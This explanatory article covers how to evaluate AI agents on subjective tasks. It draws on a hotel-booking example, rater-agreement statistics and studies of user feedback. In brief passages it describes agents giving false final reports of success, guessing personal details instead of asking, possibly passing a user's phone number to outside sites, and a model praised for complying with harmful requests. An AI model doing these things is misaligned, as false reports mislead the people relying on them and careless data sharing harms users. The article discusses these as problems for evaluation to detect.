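# Evaluating AI agents when accuracy is subjective: combining user feedback with visibility into decisions

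## What makes an agent's work hard to mark right or wrong?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over several steps, with a language model choosing each step. *Towards Pervasive Distributed Agentic Generative AI* (Molinari and Ciravegna, 2025) cites a definition by Franklin and Graesser that predates language models, in which an agent is a system that senses the environment it is in and acts on it over time in pursuit of an agenda. A language model on its own only produces text, so it needs tools to act. It writes a request with arguments, known as a tool call, to an outside function such as a search engine, a database or a payment service. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model reads before choosing the next step.

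Much of the work that people give to AI agents has no answer key. Evaluators can check code by running tests, but they can't look up the correct summary of a research field or the correct reply to an angry customer. For such tasks, they rely on what users say and do about the result, and on the record of how the agent reached it.

### A hotel near the client

Suppose an employee asks an agent to book a hotel for a work trip and says it should be "quiet, near the client, not too expensive". The agent reads the employee's calendar and finds meetings on Tuesday and Wednesday. It searches for hotels, opens the company's travel policy (which caps a room at $220 a night), compares four candidates and books one at $205, a ten-minute walk from the client's office. It then reports that it has booked a quiet hotel close to the client for two nights, within policy.

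Everything from the request to that final message is one run, which papers often call a trajectory. The trace is the stored record of the run, with its messages, tool calls, results and timings. A span is one recorded step, such as the search and the list of hotels it returned. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing how well model judges assess agents, also defines a span as a single call to a model or a tool, though hamel.dev's *evals faq* warns that software vendors vary in how they define "trace" and "span".

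The agent's final message is a self-report, and it may be false. The run's end state is what it changed in the world, here a reservation in the hotel's system. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a similar example in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. An agent may end by saying it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the database holds a reservation.

Outcome scoring looks only at the agent's final reply or the end state. Process scoring looks at the steps, such as whether the agent opened the policy before it paid or searched for the right dates. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) summarizes the difference as "did it pass?" and "how did it pass?" Either kind of scoring can be done by a person, a fixed rule in code, or a model judge, which is a language model asked to score another system's work. People and model judges usually work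 from a rubric, a written list of criteria.

In the hotel run, a few lines of code could check whether the reservation covers the right nights and whether the $205 price is below $220. "Quiet" is a matter of preference. "Near" and "not too expensive" are partly factual and partly a matter of preference. A map shows the distance and an invoice shows the price, but only the employee can say whether ten minutes on foot with a suitcase is near, and a frugal employee may find $205 expensive even if the policy allows it.

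The employee may also have requirements they never mentioned. For example, this client may often move meetings, so the booking should allow free cancellation. Such requirements can still be checked. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, built 205 scenarios around unspoken requirements covering accessibility, privacy, catastrophic risks and context, and made each requirement discoverable by an agent that explored its surroundings. The best of 16 models passed 48.3% of the scenarios. *π-Bench* (2026), a test of personal assistants, separates hidden intents, which an agent can infer from earlier sessions and files or learn by asking a question, from checklist items concrete enough for a rule to verify. An evaluator can fairly include free cancellation in the rubric if the calendar shows that the client has moved the last three meetings. Without any such hint, the agent could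 have learned of the requirement only by asking.

### Four ways accuracy becomes subjective

The short hotel request is underspecified, meaning that many different bookings would satisfy its words. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined cases where raters split over which of two model responses was better, and found that this often happened because each response answered a different but valid reading of the prompt. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for shopping and travel agents, opens with a traveller who wants a flight to New York but has forgotten to give the dates. Underspecification is the easiest of these problems to fix, because the agent can ask for the missing details. Once the employee has answered "under ten minutes on foot, under $210", code can check much of what was vague.

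Asking users what they want doesn't remove differences in taste between them. A light sleeper and a heavy sleeper can give identical instructions, stay in identical rooms and rate them differently without either being wrong. *Diverging Preferences* traces several kinds of disagreement between raters to style, including how long an answer each rater likes and what each finds pleasing in creative writing. For a single user, the right answer is still whatever that user prefers, though the preference may be a matter of degree. One simulated traveller in *AcCoRD* wants a king-size room but would be 7 out of 10 satisfied without it. Problems arise when an evaluator averages ratings across users or has a stranger rate on a user's behalf.

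Specialists may not agree on what counts as a good answer either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists use a shared rubric to rate 360 AI responses to invented mental-health messages. The intraclass correlation coefficient, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between the responses rather than from the raters, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the usual minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a wrong score could do the most damage. In interviews, each gave a coherent account of good care, but one put safety first, another keeping the person engaged, and the third attention to culture. Three raters are far too few to show how psychiatrists in general divide, but these three differed consistently, by up to 1.69 points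 on a five-point scale, which suggests that carelessness wasn't the cause.

Other expert disagreement may be noise. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts scoring the agents' analyses differed by 0.67 points on average, while the two kinds of agent being compared differed by only 0.39 points. The paper attributes this to measurement noise in a small sample. Adding raters averages out noise, but when experts belong to two schools of thought, averaging their scores produces one that neither school would give. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the causes of disagreement into the data, the task and the rater, and separates systematic from random variation within each because only systematic variation has a structure that a model could learn.

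Users' goals also change. The employee looks at the confirmation, notices on the map that the walk crosses a motorway junction, and only now cares about the route. The booking met the original request but disappoints the employee an hour later. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue in *Beyond expert users* that people often construct their preferences during the exchange. They asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and asked each about ten features. Every participant requested examples or an explanation for at least one feature before stating a preference. Examples then led to a stated preference in 85% of cases, and explanations in 75%.

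*AcCoRD* includes wishes that users form only when the agent mentions a feature, and agents handle them badly. In its shopping tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of five models from 2025 and earlier, scored 0.80 out of 1 on firm requirements that the user had merely left out, but 0.23 on wishes that the agent had to trigger. The test is probably harsher than most conversations, because the user is a language model instructed to hold such a wish back until the agent names the exact feature. It is still believable that these wishes are harder to handle than unstated requirements, since an agent can't ask about a preference that doesn't exist yet.

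### When the answer exists but costs a lot to find

Some tasks look subjective only because checking them is slow. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms taken from human and AI reviews of papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. This took 469 hours, or about nine and a half minutes per criticism. A reader with enough training and patience can determine whether a flaw exists, but its significance, which the scientists scored separately, is partly opinion. Overall verdicts combine both judgments. Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in which two committees reviewed the same submissions, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

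A faulty answer key can also make a task look hard or ambiguous. Anthropic reports that its Opus 4.5 model first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, in part because the grader rejected 96.12 where it expected 96.124991. After engineers fixed the faults and gave the model a less restrictive software setup, it scored 95%. A precise key can still measure the wrong thing. The same model "failed" a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off.

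Spending more on checking an agent's work won't always settle whether it is right. Someone could leave a sound meter in the hotel room overnight, which would be expensive but would establish how loud the room is, and whether 38 decibels counts as quiet would still depend on the sleeper.

### The statistics evaluators use

Users, experts and model judges all make errors, and a few statistics describe how many and what kind. *BIABench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse microscope images, reports several of these statistics. An expert cell biologist marked each rubric item pass or fail for 20 runs, and a model judge scored the same items.

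The base rate of faults is the share of all items that are faulty. The expert failed 251 of the 922 items that both the expert and the judge decided, so the base rate was 27%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that a judge wrongly flags, here 48 of 671, or 7%. The judge also missed 68 of the 251 faults. Of its 231 flags, 183 were right, or 79%, but this share depends heavily on the base rate. If only 36 items in every thousand were faulty, a judge with the same error rates would catch about 26 of them and raise about 69 false alarms, so fewer than three in ten of its flags would be right.

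Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. If one rater gives three hotels 2, 3 and 4 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1, even though the raters disagree on every hotel's score. For this reason, James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus* against reading correlation as agreement.

AUC (area under the curve) suits a judge that gives each run a suspicion score instead of a yes or no. The curve plots faults caught against false alarms as the threshold for flagging changes. AUC equals the chance that a randomly picked faulty run gets a higher score than a randomly picked sound one, so guessing gives 0.5. Two faulty runs and three sound ones make six faulty-sound pairs, and a judge that orders five correctly has an AUC of 0.83.

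Agreement coefficients correct for luck. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement follows from how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. On the rubric items that *BIABench* ranks as critical, the judge and the expert agreed 97% of the time, which sounds superb. The expert, however, had failed only 8 of those 221 items, and the judge caught four. Two raters who pass nearly everything will agree about 93% of the time by luck, so the judge had covered only about half of the distance from there to 100%, and its kappa was 0.52. A judge that passed every item unread would have agreed with the expert 96% of the time, with a kappa of zero.

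Krippendorff's alpha also measures agreement beyond chance, and it works for any number of raters. It tolerates missing ratings, and it can treat ratings that are close on a scale as a smaller disagreement than ratings that are far apart. Its value is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Jafari and colleagues report an alpha of −0.203 for one of the factors the psychiatrists rated, which means they disagreed about 20% more than chance would predict.

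### What users can know and what a trace can show

After two nights, the employee knows whether the room was quiet. Even a complete trace lacks this information because the agent's run ended before anyone slept there. The employee also knows what "not too expensive" meant, whether the agent's questions were annoying, and whether a colleague rebooked the whole trip by phone.

The employee can't tell from the confirmation whether the agent read the travel policy or stayed under the cap by chance, how many hotels it compared, or whether it passed a phone number to three booking sites. The trace can show all of this. Without it, a lucky run looks the same as a competent one. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, notes that an agent may reach the correct outcome by guessing personal details it should have asked for. *GroundEval* (2026) cites earlier work showing that training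 on outcomes alone can reward wrong reasoning that reaches a right answer.

The employee's opinion also carries little weight on some qualities. Saracay and colleagues borrow from economics a way of sorting a product's features by what a buyer needs in order to judge them. A guest can judge the hotel's price from the invoice and its quiet by spending a night there. Checking whether the fire doors meet the building code takes an inspector, so a guest's five-star rating is no evidence about them.

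Some facts are unknown to the user and missing from the trace. If the search tool never returned a quieter hotel one street away, the employee doesn't know it exists, and the trace has no record of it.

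## How can quality be measured when reasonable people disagree?

Evaluators of subjective work usually ask several people to rate each item, then reduce the ratings to one label, such as the majority vote or the median. A model judge passes if it matches these labels often enough. This makes sense when raters disagree because some of them were careless, but less sense when two different ratings of the same hotel booking are both defensible. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this condition rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*.

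An earlier workshop paper from the same group, *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, distinguishes two causes of disagreement. Ambiguity arises when the instructions leave out context that a rater needs, and vagueness arises when nobody has properly defined a concept such as "stereotype". A rater deciding whether a hotel is "near the client" may face both if they don't know whether the traveller has a heavy suitcase (ambiguity) or how many minutes away counts as near (vagueness). More context and tighter definitions help, but few rubrics can cover every case.

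### What a forced choice hides

In a forced choice, a rater picks one option even if several seem reasonable. The rater can instead mark every defensible option, producing what Guerdan and colleagues call a response set. A yes-or-no question allows three response sets: only "yes", only "no", or both.

Suppose 100 employees check the hotel booking. Item A is whether a ten-minute walk is near, and the employees hold firm but opposite views. Item B is whether $205 is a reasonable price, and all 100 think either answer is defensible. When they have to choose, 60 happen to pick "yes".

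| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Accept only "yes" | 60 | 0 |
| Accept only "no" | 40 | 0 |
| Accept both | 0 | 100 |
| Forced choice: "yes" | 60 | 60 |
| Forced choice: "no" | 40 | 40 |

An evaluator who collects only forced choices can't tell items A and B apart, because both split 60/40. But on item A the evaluator has to decide whose idea of "near" matters, while on item B a judge that gives the less popular answer hasn't made a mistake.

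Guerdan and colleagues, who first titled their paper *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separate three reasons why ratings vary. Raters may interpret the item differently, they may slip, or they may find several options reasonable and have to pick one. The paper combines these in one equation:

O = F(Eθ)

θ (theta) is the share of raters who would settle on each response set if they answered carefully. E is a table of error rates, giving the chance that a rater who would carefully settle on one response set reports another. F gives the chance that a rater picks each option, given the response set. O is the resulting split of forced choices, which is all the evaluator observes.

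On item B, everyone accepts both answers and picks "yes" 60% of the time, so the "yes" share is 0.6 when nobody makes errors. If a tenth of the raters overlook the case for "no" and would mark only "yes", the share rises to 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64, although nobody's considered view has changed.

The calculation can't be reversed, because a 60/40 split could also come from 30 people who accept only "yes", 20 who accept only "no", and 50 who accept both and split 30 to 20. Adding raters would give a more precise estimate of the split but wouldn't reveal which mixture produced it. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even if raters make no mistakes, an evaluator can recover θ from forced choices only when the question has a separate option for every response set. A yes-or-no question therefore needs a third option, "either is defensible", which raters are told to choose whenever both answers seem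 reasonable. The employees would then split 60/40/0 on item A and 0/0/100 on item B.

The missing information matters when choosing a model judge. Suppose one judge rates both answers to item B as defensible, as all 100 people do, but picks "no" when it has to choose. Another judge rates only "yes" as defensible. Scored against the majority label, "yes", the first judge is wrong and the second is right, even though the first judge's ratings are closer to people's. Guerdan and colleagues propose comparing the share of raters who would accept each option with the judge's own shares. For item B, the human shares are 1 for "yes" and 1 for "no". The first judge matches them exactly, while the second, with shares of 1 and 0, has a squared error of 1.

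In tests on 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, Guerdan and colleagues found that judges selected by forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. Performance means how well a judge does the job it was chosen for, such as deciding which outputs to block or estimating how many have some property. In one case from an earlier round of the experiments, a standard agreement measure favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude 3.5 Sonnet for judging the fluency of summaries. Using GPT-3.5 Turbo would have increased the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries by 28 percentage points.

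These figures depend on simulated human response sets, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. Guerdan and colleagues varied the chance that someone who picked the negative option would also have accepted the positive one. When that chance stayed below about 0.2 to 0.3, comparing the full split of forced choices worked nearly as well as using response sets. They collected actual response sets from the model judges, and on the fluency task the same chance ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 between judges, so models differ in how they choose when both options seem acceptable. How far people differ from models, and therefore how much forced choice distorts evaluations in practice, has yet to be measured.

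Response sets take raters more effort, but an evaluator may not need many. In the simulations, 100 ratings collected both ways were enough to estimate F and gain most of the benefit.

### Why a judge can seem to beat people

Pooling ratings can also make a judge look better than the people it is compared with. Suppose five people score a reply 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, and a judge gives it 3. The judge matches the median, but only three of the ten possible pairs of people agree, so a report might compare 100% agreement for the judge with 30% for humans. Yet three of the five people gave the same score as the judge. The judge's figure is higher because it was compared with the median, which smooths out individual quirks, while the people were compared with one another.

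A fairer baseline compares each person's score with the median of the others' scores. In this example, the three people who gave 3 match the median and the other two don't, so the human figure doubles to 60%.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applied this baseline to three sets of ratings from software engineering. Three people had rated each of 1,163 code summaries, six had rated each of 400 commit messages (programmers' notes on changes to code), and nine students had rated the readability of 124 Java snippets. The paper then grouped the items by how closely the raters agreed.

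A commit message counted as low consensus when its scores spanned at least two points on a scale from 0 to 4. This was true of 45% of the messages for how well they described what had changed, and 50% for how well they explained why. All six raters gave the same score on only 8.5% of messages for "what" and 21% for "why". Krippendorff's alpha was 0.57 for "what" and 0.69 for "why" across all messages, but only 0.24 and 0.40 in the low-consensus groups. The code summaries had far fewer low-consensus items, between 3% and 12%. The comparison is loose, though, because the cutoffs differed and the summaries had three raters instead of six, which left fewer chances to disagree.

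How GPT-4 compared with people on the contested "why" scores depended heavily on the baseline. GPT-4's agreement with the pooled label was 0.63, while the human raters' agreement with one another was 0.40. A held-out person reached 0.57, close enough to GPT-4's score that the difference could be chance. GPT-4 was ahead by 0.03 in one further check and behind by 0.04 in another. When He and colleagues treated GPT-4 as a seventh rater and compared it with each person separately, it kept a small but statistically significant lead on these messages.

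Sorting items by disagreement can also make a judge look better than the human raters. An item counts as contested only if the raters diverge on it, so their measured agreement on contested items is low by construction. The judge's scores aren't used in the sorting, so they aren't lowered in the same way. He and colleagues tested the effect on the code summaries by putting a person in the judge's place. They held out one of the three raters, picked the summaries on which the other two disagreed, and repeated this for each rater. On whether a summary captured the code's content, the held-out person "beat" the other two by 0.48 on Java and 0.39 on Python. GPT-4-turbo, scored on the same summaries against the same two people, beat them by only 0.26 and 0.30. Since every rater took a turn as the judge, the held-out person's lead can't reflect superior judgment.

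Across all items, the best judge from each original study scored below the held-out people in every comparison, though the gap on readability could be due to chance. Newer models did not consistently do better. Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than GPT-4 on "what" (0.54 against 0.41) but lower on "why" (0.60 against 0.75). Held-out people scored 0.65 on "what" and 0.78 on "why". He and colleagues reused the original studies' prompts, which earlier researchers had chosen for older models, so new prompts might close some of the gap.

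They also tested two methods that combine the verdicts of several model judges. On readability, both scored slightly above the held-out people, and one, CodeVisionary, had a statistically significant lead in a further check. But the nine students agreed so little about readability (alpha of 0.23) that a high score there is weak evidence of good judgment.

For anyone who needs a single number, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement, which is 0 for a random scorer and 1 for a judge as close to the human ratings as people are to one another:

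HCA = Σ w(R − J) / Σ w(R − H)

For each item, R is the average distance between a random scorer's score and the human ratings, J is the same measure for the judge, and H is the same measure for another human. The item's weight w is R − H, or zero if H is greater than R. On a five-point scale where all scores are equally common, ratings of 5, 5 and 5 give R = 2 and H = 0, so the item has a weight of 2. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 give R = 1.73 and H = 2.67, so the item has a weight of zero.

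This suits a test of whether a judge gets clear cases right. The contested "why" messages make up half of the items but carry 17% of the weight. But if the scores of 1, 3 and 5 come from three travellers with different tastes, HCA leaves out a case where a good agent would have treated each traveller differently.

### Criteria that change during grading

Both methods assume that raters know their own standards. Guerdan and colleagues define θ by the answers that a careful rater would consistently endorse. But Shankar and colleagues, in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), found that standards often take shape during grading. They watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that turns written criteria into automatic checks and compares the results with the user's own grades. Participants needed criteria to grade, but grading led them to add new criteria and reinterpret old ones, which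 the researchers called criteria drift. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs a participant had seen, so nobody could have written them all in advance.

A study of nine people using one tool can't show how common drift is, but the idea has lasted. The *evals faq* on hamel.dev, which Shankar co-wrote, advises teams to read real outputs and note what goes wrong before they build automatic evaluators. In a study by Saracay and colleagues, sweater shoppers similarly formed preferences after seeing examples. People who use browser agents also sometimes change their goals partway through a task.

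A sound judge can look bad when a human grader's standards drift. A travel manager grading 50 bookings might pass the first 20 without considering cancellation terms. If booking 21 then costs the company $400 because the client moved a meeting, the manager might start failing every booking that doesn't allow free cancellation. A judge that applied this rule from the start would disagree with the manager on some of the first 20, and the evaluator would count those cases as the judge's errors. Averaging over more managers wouldn't fix this if they all learn the same lesson partway through.

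The manager could regrade the first 20 once the criteria stop changing. This takes time but makes all 50 grades comparable. Recording the rubric version used for each grade also helps. Fixing the rubric on the first day would also keep the grades consistent, but they would be based on a standard the manager no longer believes in.

### Whose judgment counts

Even with settled criteria and well-designed questions, an evaluator has to choose whose ratings to use and how to combine them, and these choices can determine which agent ranks highest.

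Suppose 100 employees need hotels. Sixty prefer a cheaper room ten minutes from the client, and 40 a more expensive one next door. Of the 50 engineers, who carry equipment, 35 want the hotel next door, compared with 5 of the 50 office staff. One agent always books the cheaper room. Another asks each traveller which room they prefer and books it. The table shows the percentage of bookings that each agent gets right, or that raters approve of, under four standards.

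| Standard | Always books cheaper | Asks each traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 100 | 60 |
| Ratings from all employees | 60 | 52 |
| Ratings from the traveller's own group | 30 (engineers), 90 (office staff) | 58 (engineers), 82 (office staff) |
| The traveller's own rating | 60 | 100 |

The majority label makes "cheaper" the right answer for everyone, so the agent loses 40 points for listening to its users. A majority label is inexpensive and works well when the question has a factual answer and disagreement is mostly error, as with whether a booking covers the correct nights. For matters of taste, it discards the minority's view and any sign that a minority exists.

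Keeping the full distribution of ratings shows how much raters disagree. It also lets the evaluator choose a threshold later, a choice Guerdan and colleagues treat as a policy decision. If 40% of raters find a reply offensive, a filter with a cutoff of 50% lets it through and one with a cutoff of 30% blocks it. But the distribution doesn't show which users hold which view. The agent that asks still comes second in the table, because most of the raters who judge its bookings for the 40 want something else. Estimating the distribution also takes many ratings per item. With ten raters, an approval rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points.

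Scoring each group separately reverses the order, with the agent that asks now averaging 70 against 60. It also shows that the other agent serves engineers badly, which an overall score of 60 hides. The engineers' score still misrepresents the 15 who wanted the cheaper room. Someone also has to choose the groups, and a split by age would reveal nothing here if age has no bearing on luggage. Each further split shrinks the samples. If 100 ratings give a margin of error of 10 points overall, dividing them into ten equal groups raises the margin to about 30 points in each group.

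An evaluator who uses a single panel makes a similar choice, perhaps without noticing. The model Guerdan and colleagues use starts from a population of raters, such as all the users in a region, women over 45 or licensed radiologists. A majority of radiologists may find a report clear when a majority of patients do not, and both votes may be accurate measurements.

The traveller's own rating captures individual taste, but it is poor evidence for comparing travellers, since one person's 4 may be another's 3. Each run usually gets only one such rating, so there is no other to check it against for mistakes, and many users never leave one. Code or an inspector still needs to check the dates, the price cap and the fire doors.

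An evaluator who keeps every rating, along with who gave it, can compute any of these scores later. For this reason, He et al. recommend that benchmarks publish each rater's scores. The code-summary data they reanalysed list three ratings for each summary but don't identify the raters, so nobody can use them to score a judge by group or by person.

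## How is user feedback collected, and whose views does it capture?

A traveller's own rating reflects their taste better than a panel's would, but the evaluator has to obtain it. Evaluators can collect explicit feedback, which is the ratings or comments users give when asked, or implicit feedback, which is signs of approval or frustration in what users write or do anyway, such as repeating a request or deleting the agent's work. Most users don't answer when asked, and their behaviour is easy to misread.

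### Thumbs, stars, comments and corrections

A thumbs-down takes one click and carries very little information. If the employee gives one to the hotel booking, the cause could be the price, the walking distance or the tone of the agent's message. A star rating shows how displeased the employee is, but it takes a comment to explain why. A correction such as "I need free cancellation" is even more useful because it describes what the agent should have done, and an evaluator can often turn it into a rubric item.

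People give quick feedback more often than written comments. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. Of these, 76% had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, 63% had said whether a regenerated answer was better than the first, and 29% had written a comment. These percentages overstate how common feedback is, because the researchers recruited partly by screening for people who had given it. ChatGPT also didn't let users change their feedback after sending it, so an employee who clicked thumbs-up on the hotel confirmation and later noticed the motorway junction on the walking route couldn't have changed the rating.

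The timing of a feedback request affects what people rate. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, asked users of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, for a rating of one to five stars each time the agent finished a piece of work and stopped. This ties the rating to something specific the user has just seen. They averaged the ratings within each session, which can hide how a session ended. If an agent earns 5 stars for finding hotels, 5 for comparing them and 1 for booking the wrong week, the session scores 3.7. A single rating at the end would probably reflect the failure but wouldn't show where it happened.

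Some qualities only become apparent later. The employee can judge the agent's questions right after the run but can't judge the noise until after a night in the room, so an evaluator might ask about the conversation immediately and about the hotel after checkout. However, *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2018 field experiment on recommender systems as evidence that frequent requests for feedback can lower satisfaction.

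Users may also not understand what the feedback options mean or which item they are rating, according to Microsoft's design guidance. In the hotel run, a request like OpenHands's "Rate the agent's performance" could refer to the room, the final message or a ten-minute wait. *Feedback by Design* (2026) argues that a thumbs-down button or a text box isn't enough, because people give detail only when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort. It argues that the interface should help them put the problem into words. After a thumbs-down, for example, the agent could ask whether the problem was the price, the location or the room. ChatGPT was offering categories like these by May 2024.

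Users may rate a chatbot generously even when the question they are asked is clear. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) compared users' own ratings of chatbots with scores that a model assigned to the same users' interview answers. The users' ratings were much more lenient, and the two sets of scores correlated only weakly. The model may have been too strict, as Chen and colleagues found model judges to be when predicting users' star ratings. But a uniformly strict model would lower every score without weakening the correlation, so either one of the measures is noisy or they capture different things.

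### How few people answer

OpenHands users rated 1,747 of more than 36,000 sessions, or about 5%. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a coding assistant used inside Google, where developers clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on about 0.6% of turns. Those clicks covered 2% of conversations, so response rates can be compared only when they use the same unit.

Chang and colleagues write that only 1–3% of users give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They cite *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which didn't measure a response rate and whose only source there is a May 2024 blog post from Nebuly, a company that sells analysis of user feedback. The blurb for a Nebuly talk nine months later, AI Accelerator Institute's *How to build your own LLM user feedback loop with Nebuly* (2025), puts the share below 1%. Neither paper gives a sample or a period for its figure, and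 Nebuly has a reason to stress how few people click thumbs because it sells an alternative. The measured rates from OpenHands and Google are better evidence, though each describes one coding tool.

A low response rate biases an average only when people's opinions are related to whether they answer. For example, if 1,000 employees use the hotel agent and those with strong opinions answer more often, the average rating may not reflect the views of all 1,000.

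| Rating they would give | Employees | Share who answer | Ratings received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 stars | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| 3 stars | 600 | 2% | 12 |
| 1 star | 200 | 5% | 10 |

The average opinion is 3.0 stars, but the 42 ratings received average 3.48. In general,

average of those who answer − average of everyone = Cov(p, y) / p̄

where y is the rating a user would give, p is the chance that the user answers, and p̄ is the average of that chance. Cov(p, y) is the covariance, which is positive when happier users answer more. Here it is 0.02, and dividing by 0.042 gives the error of 0.48. The number of users doesn't appear in the formula, so 100,000 employees would produce about 4,200 ratings and the same error.

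Now suppose the company adds a complaint button to the confirmation, and the response rate among employees who would give the agent one star rises from 5% to 10%. The average rating received drops by half a star, to 3.0, although neither the agent nor anyone's opinion of it has changed.

The table's numbers are invented, but Microsoft also warns in its guidance that users with moderate views may stay silent. Chen and colleagues compared rated and unrated sessions on 15 features, including the tone of the user's messages and the kinds of mistake the agent made. Only the number of messages differed much. A randomly chosen rated session had more messages than a randomly chosen unrated one about 66% of the time, ignoring ties. They infer that silent users probably run into similar problems. The comparison is better evidence that rated sessions reflect the agent's usual faults than that their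 average rating reflects all users' views, because the same features only weakly predicted the star ratings in rated sessions.

People who give feedback also tend to be heavier users. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, daily users were somewhat more likely to click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were somewhat more likely to write comments. Among the 78 respondents who hadn't reported giving feedback, the most common reason was not knowing that they could. An employee who tried the hotel agent once and went back to booking by phone is probably among the least likely to rate it.

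### What users write without being asked

Nam and colleagues looked for feedback in the messages developers were already typing. They sampled 372 Google developers who had each made more than ten requests over nine weeks in 2025, which gave about 6,300 conversations and 36,000 user messages. A language model labelled the feeling in each follow-up message on a five-point scale, and the researchers treated the label as a rating of the assistant's previous reply. Because the model tended to mistake pasted error logs for anger, they had it extract the developer's own words and score only those.

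The model classified about 7% of messages as negative and 1% as positive, which gave 13 times as many signals as the thumbs ratings. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, and the model matched their labels on 85% of negative messages, 69% of positive ones and 75% of neutral ones. The neutral figure matters most because the model called three-quarters of all messages neutral. If a quarter of those carried some feeling, the method missed it in about 19% of messages, more than twice the share it caught. A third of conversations had only one user message and so gave no signal. These may include both employees who got the right hotel at the first attempt and employees who gave up.

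Nam and colleagues tested whether sentiment predicted continued use. They averaged each developer's sentiment scores over four weeks and checked whether that person used the assistant at all in the next four. The correlation was 0.15, which was statistically significant but means that sentiment accounted for only about 2% of the variation in who came back. The analysis excluded developers with ten or fewer requests, including those who tried the tool and quickly quit, which may have hidden a stronger link.

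Average satisfaction also depends on what people are trying to do. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 378 coding conversations from public chat logs. Users were less satisfied when improving existing code or writing code to meet set requirements than when asking factual questions or designing algorithms, and satisfaction fell as conversations got longer. An agent's scores could therefore drop just because users began trusting it with harder work.

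Other researchers look for complaints, whether or not they sound emotional. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used two public collections of conversations: WildChat, where people used a free chatbot for everyday tasks, and LMSYS, where many came to test models. It counted a message as negative feedback if the user rephrased a request, pointed out an error, explained how to fix one or asked for something missing. In 109 hand-labelled conversations, more than half of the user messages in later turns contained feedback, and little of it was positive. The usual share is probably lower, since 75 of the conversations came from an earlier set chosen because users had given feedback in them.

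Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve a model. They had a stronger model rewrite the replies users had complained about, either using the complaint or working from the original request alone, and trained a model on the rewrites. Using the complaints helped on a test of short questions written by researchers but not on one with longer, more complex requests.

Feedback that users give in conversation is a noisy training signal. Models have trouble finding it. The one that Liu and colleagues used caught only 36% of the feedback in their hand-labelled conversations, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback. Praise can also mislead, because some LMSYS users praised a model for going along with attempts to get harmful content. And many complaints are personal. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026)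 gives the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The paper's filter model judged that only 47.9% of complaints should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The rest may be good evidence about one user's preferences, but they add noise when training a model for everyone.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that part of the problem is how researchers measure improvement. They planted errors in 2,000 answers and asked two models to improve each one, with or without a simulated user complaint. The smaller model fixed 78% of the errors with the complaint and 43% without it, while the larger model fixed 96% and 86%. They then asked a model judge, which didn't see the complaint, to choose between the two versions. When the larger model had fixed the error only with the complaint, the judge preferred the corrected answer just 55% of the time. With real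 complaints the figure was 34%, but that result is less reliable because a model decided whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, and a human check of those decisions gave a kappa of only 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors.

Liu and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. On LMSYS, a scoring model that was shown the user's complaint preferred the rewrite that used it in 48% of cases. Without the complaint, the model preferred that rewrite in only 19%. An evaluator who ignores complaints because a model judge finds no improvement may be discarding the only evidence of what the user wanted.

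### What users do

Chang and colleagues used webcams to track the eyes of 59 paid workers, and recorded their mouse movements, as they read chatbot answers to 1,336 questions about topics from Wikipedia. In 695 comparisons of two answers, models that read only the text predicted the preferred answer about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. However, the researchers picked the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested on, which tends to inflate accuracy. With every measurement included, accuracy was 61%. The mouse data were more informative than the gaze data, partly because people have to scroll through long answers. Both may be less informative for agents that work unattended or return only a short message, such as a three-line hotel confirmation.

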